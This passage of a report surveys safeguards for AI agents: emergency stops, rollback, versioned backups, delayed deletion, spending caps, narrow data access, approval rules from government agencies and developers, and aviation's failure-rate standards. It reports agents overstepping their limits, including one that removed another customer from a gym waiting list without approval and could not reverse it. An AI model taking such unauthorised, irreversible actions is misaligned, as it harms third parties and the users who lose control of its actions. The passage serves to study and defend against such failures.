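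Stopping agents can leave jobs half finished, so the company also needs a way to complete or undo them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a policy for Australian government bodies, combines emergency stops with rollback to the last known safe state. Agents must also be unable to turn off the emergency stop.

### Limiting the cost of one failure

Some safeguards, such as backups, assume that an agent will eventually make a serious mistake. The PocketOS and Mastiff cases showed that a backup has to be out of the agents' reach and has to work. Even then, it can fail if it copies mistakes. If an agent garbles the customer records on Monday and the nightly backup overwrites the last good copy, the company has no correct version left. It should therefore keep older versions as well.

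Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. A 48-hour delay would probably save a database that employees use every day, but not an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year. A company could set longer delays for data that people rarely use. For logs, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the stricter practice of holding every deletion request until a person approves it. Without the logs, people may be unable to work out what else went wrong.

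Spending limits can reduce the damage from faulty payments. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything above it. A flawed agent could still pay the wrong people, but it couldn't empty the company's account.

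When many agents can issue refunds, the spending limit has to apply to the whole group, since 10,000 agents that can each refund $1,000 a day could together lose $10 million in a day. A company-wide limit of $50,000 a day would prevent this, though a mistake that nobody notices for a week could still cost $350,000. The limit would also delay legitimate refunds on a busy day.

Backups and delayed deletion don't help once an agent has disclosed private data. A company can limit the damage by restricting what each agent can read. If it has a million customers and gives each of its 10,000 agents access to a separate 100, one agent's mistake exposes at most 100 people. Terminal 3 goes further and hides employees' salaries and bank details from its payroll agent. The agent sees only reference numbers, while secure hardware does the calculations. This works for payroll because the agent doesn't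 need to understand the private information, but an agent that answers customers' complaints has to read them.

### Rules from governments and developers

The six-agency guidance that CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released with its partners on 1 May advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies want the people who design or run the system to decide which actions need approval, so that an agent can't decide for itself that a deletion is routine. They would let several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but would also require a person's approval when the stakes are high.

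In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated some of this advice after an agent changed a gym's booking system to get its user into a class. The agent removed another customer from the waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting a place. The agency advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

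| Source | Before a destructive or irreversible action |
| --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | A person approves high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records |
| IMDA | A person approves; the system refuses if no reviewer is available |
| Digital Transformation Agency | People must be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions |
| Anthropic, for Claude Code | An automated check blocks mass deletion of cloud storage and similar actions unless the user has clearly authorised them |
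| Tencent, for CodeBuddy | The user approves shell commands, but one approval can cover later uses in the same project |

Governments mostly ask for a person's approval, while Anthropic has moved towards automated checks. The difference is smaller for the most dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its automated check is designed to always block sending private data to outsiders. To send it, a user must leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

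CodeBuddy's lasting approvals save time, but a user who allows a command while working on a test copy may have allowed it for a live database too. Tencent says CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, but a wrong deletion may look the same as a correct one.

Most of these practices are advice or a developer's default settings, and many users loosen the defaults. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing rule that allowed some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Technical standards are at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking the public for input when it announced its programme for AI agents in February 2026 (NIST, 2026).

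### Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard

The rules for AI agents specify which actions need a check, whereas aviation regulators also set a numerical limit on how often a disaster may happen. The FAA allows each kind of catastrophic system failure no more than about once per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators also try to identify failures before they happen. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator has modelled thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Neither industry can safely use trial and error to find an acceptable failure rate.

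Aviation's rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours wouldn't make the hypothetical company safe, because its agents would run for far more hours than an airliner flies. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year has about a 0.0003% annual chance of any one such failure. If 10,000 agents work around the clock, they accumulate about 88 million hours a year, so the same rate would give the company an 8% chance of a catastrophe each year.

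The method behind the number is also hard to apply to AI agents. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by testing many pumps and studying how they wear out. They can then calculate how often two separate pumps fail together. A language model doesn't wear out, and two copies may fail on the same input. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, while a company may change its agents' model several times a year and lose much of its evidence about p each time.

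An aircraft part also has a limited job, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. An agent with access to a command line can combine commands in ways nobody has listed. Narrow permissions reduce the number of ways an agent can fail, which is another reason to prefer them. A company could reasonably estimate the failure rate of an agent that only merges duplicate addresses, but not of one that can do anything an employee can do with a computer.

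Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic transfers better, because a company can apply it without knowing p. It can consider its agents, passwords and approval gates one at a time and ask what would happen if each failed completely. If one stolen password could erase both the customer records and their backups, the company needs to separate access to them, however reliable its agents have been.
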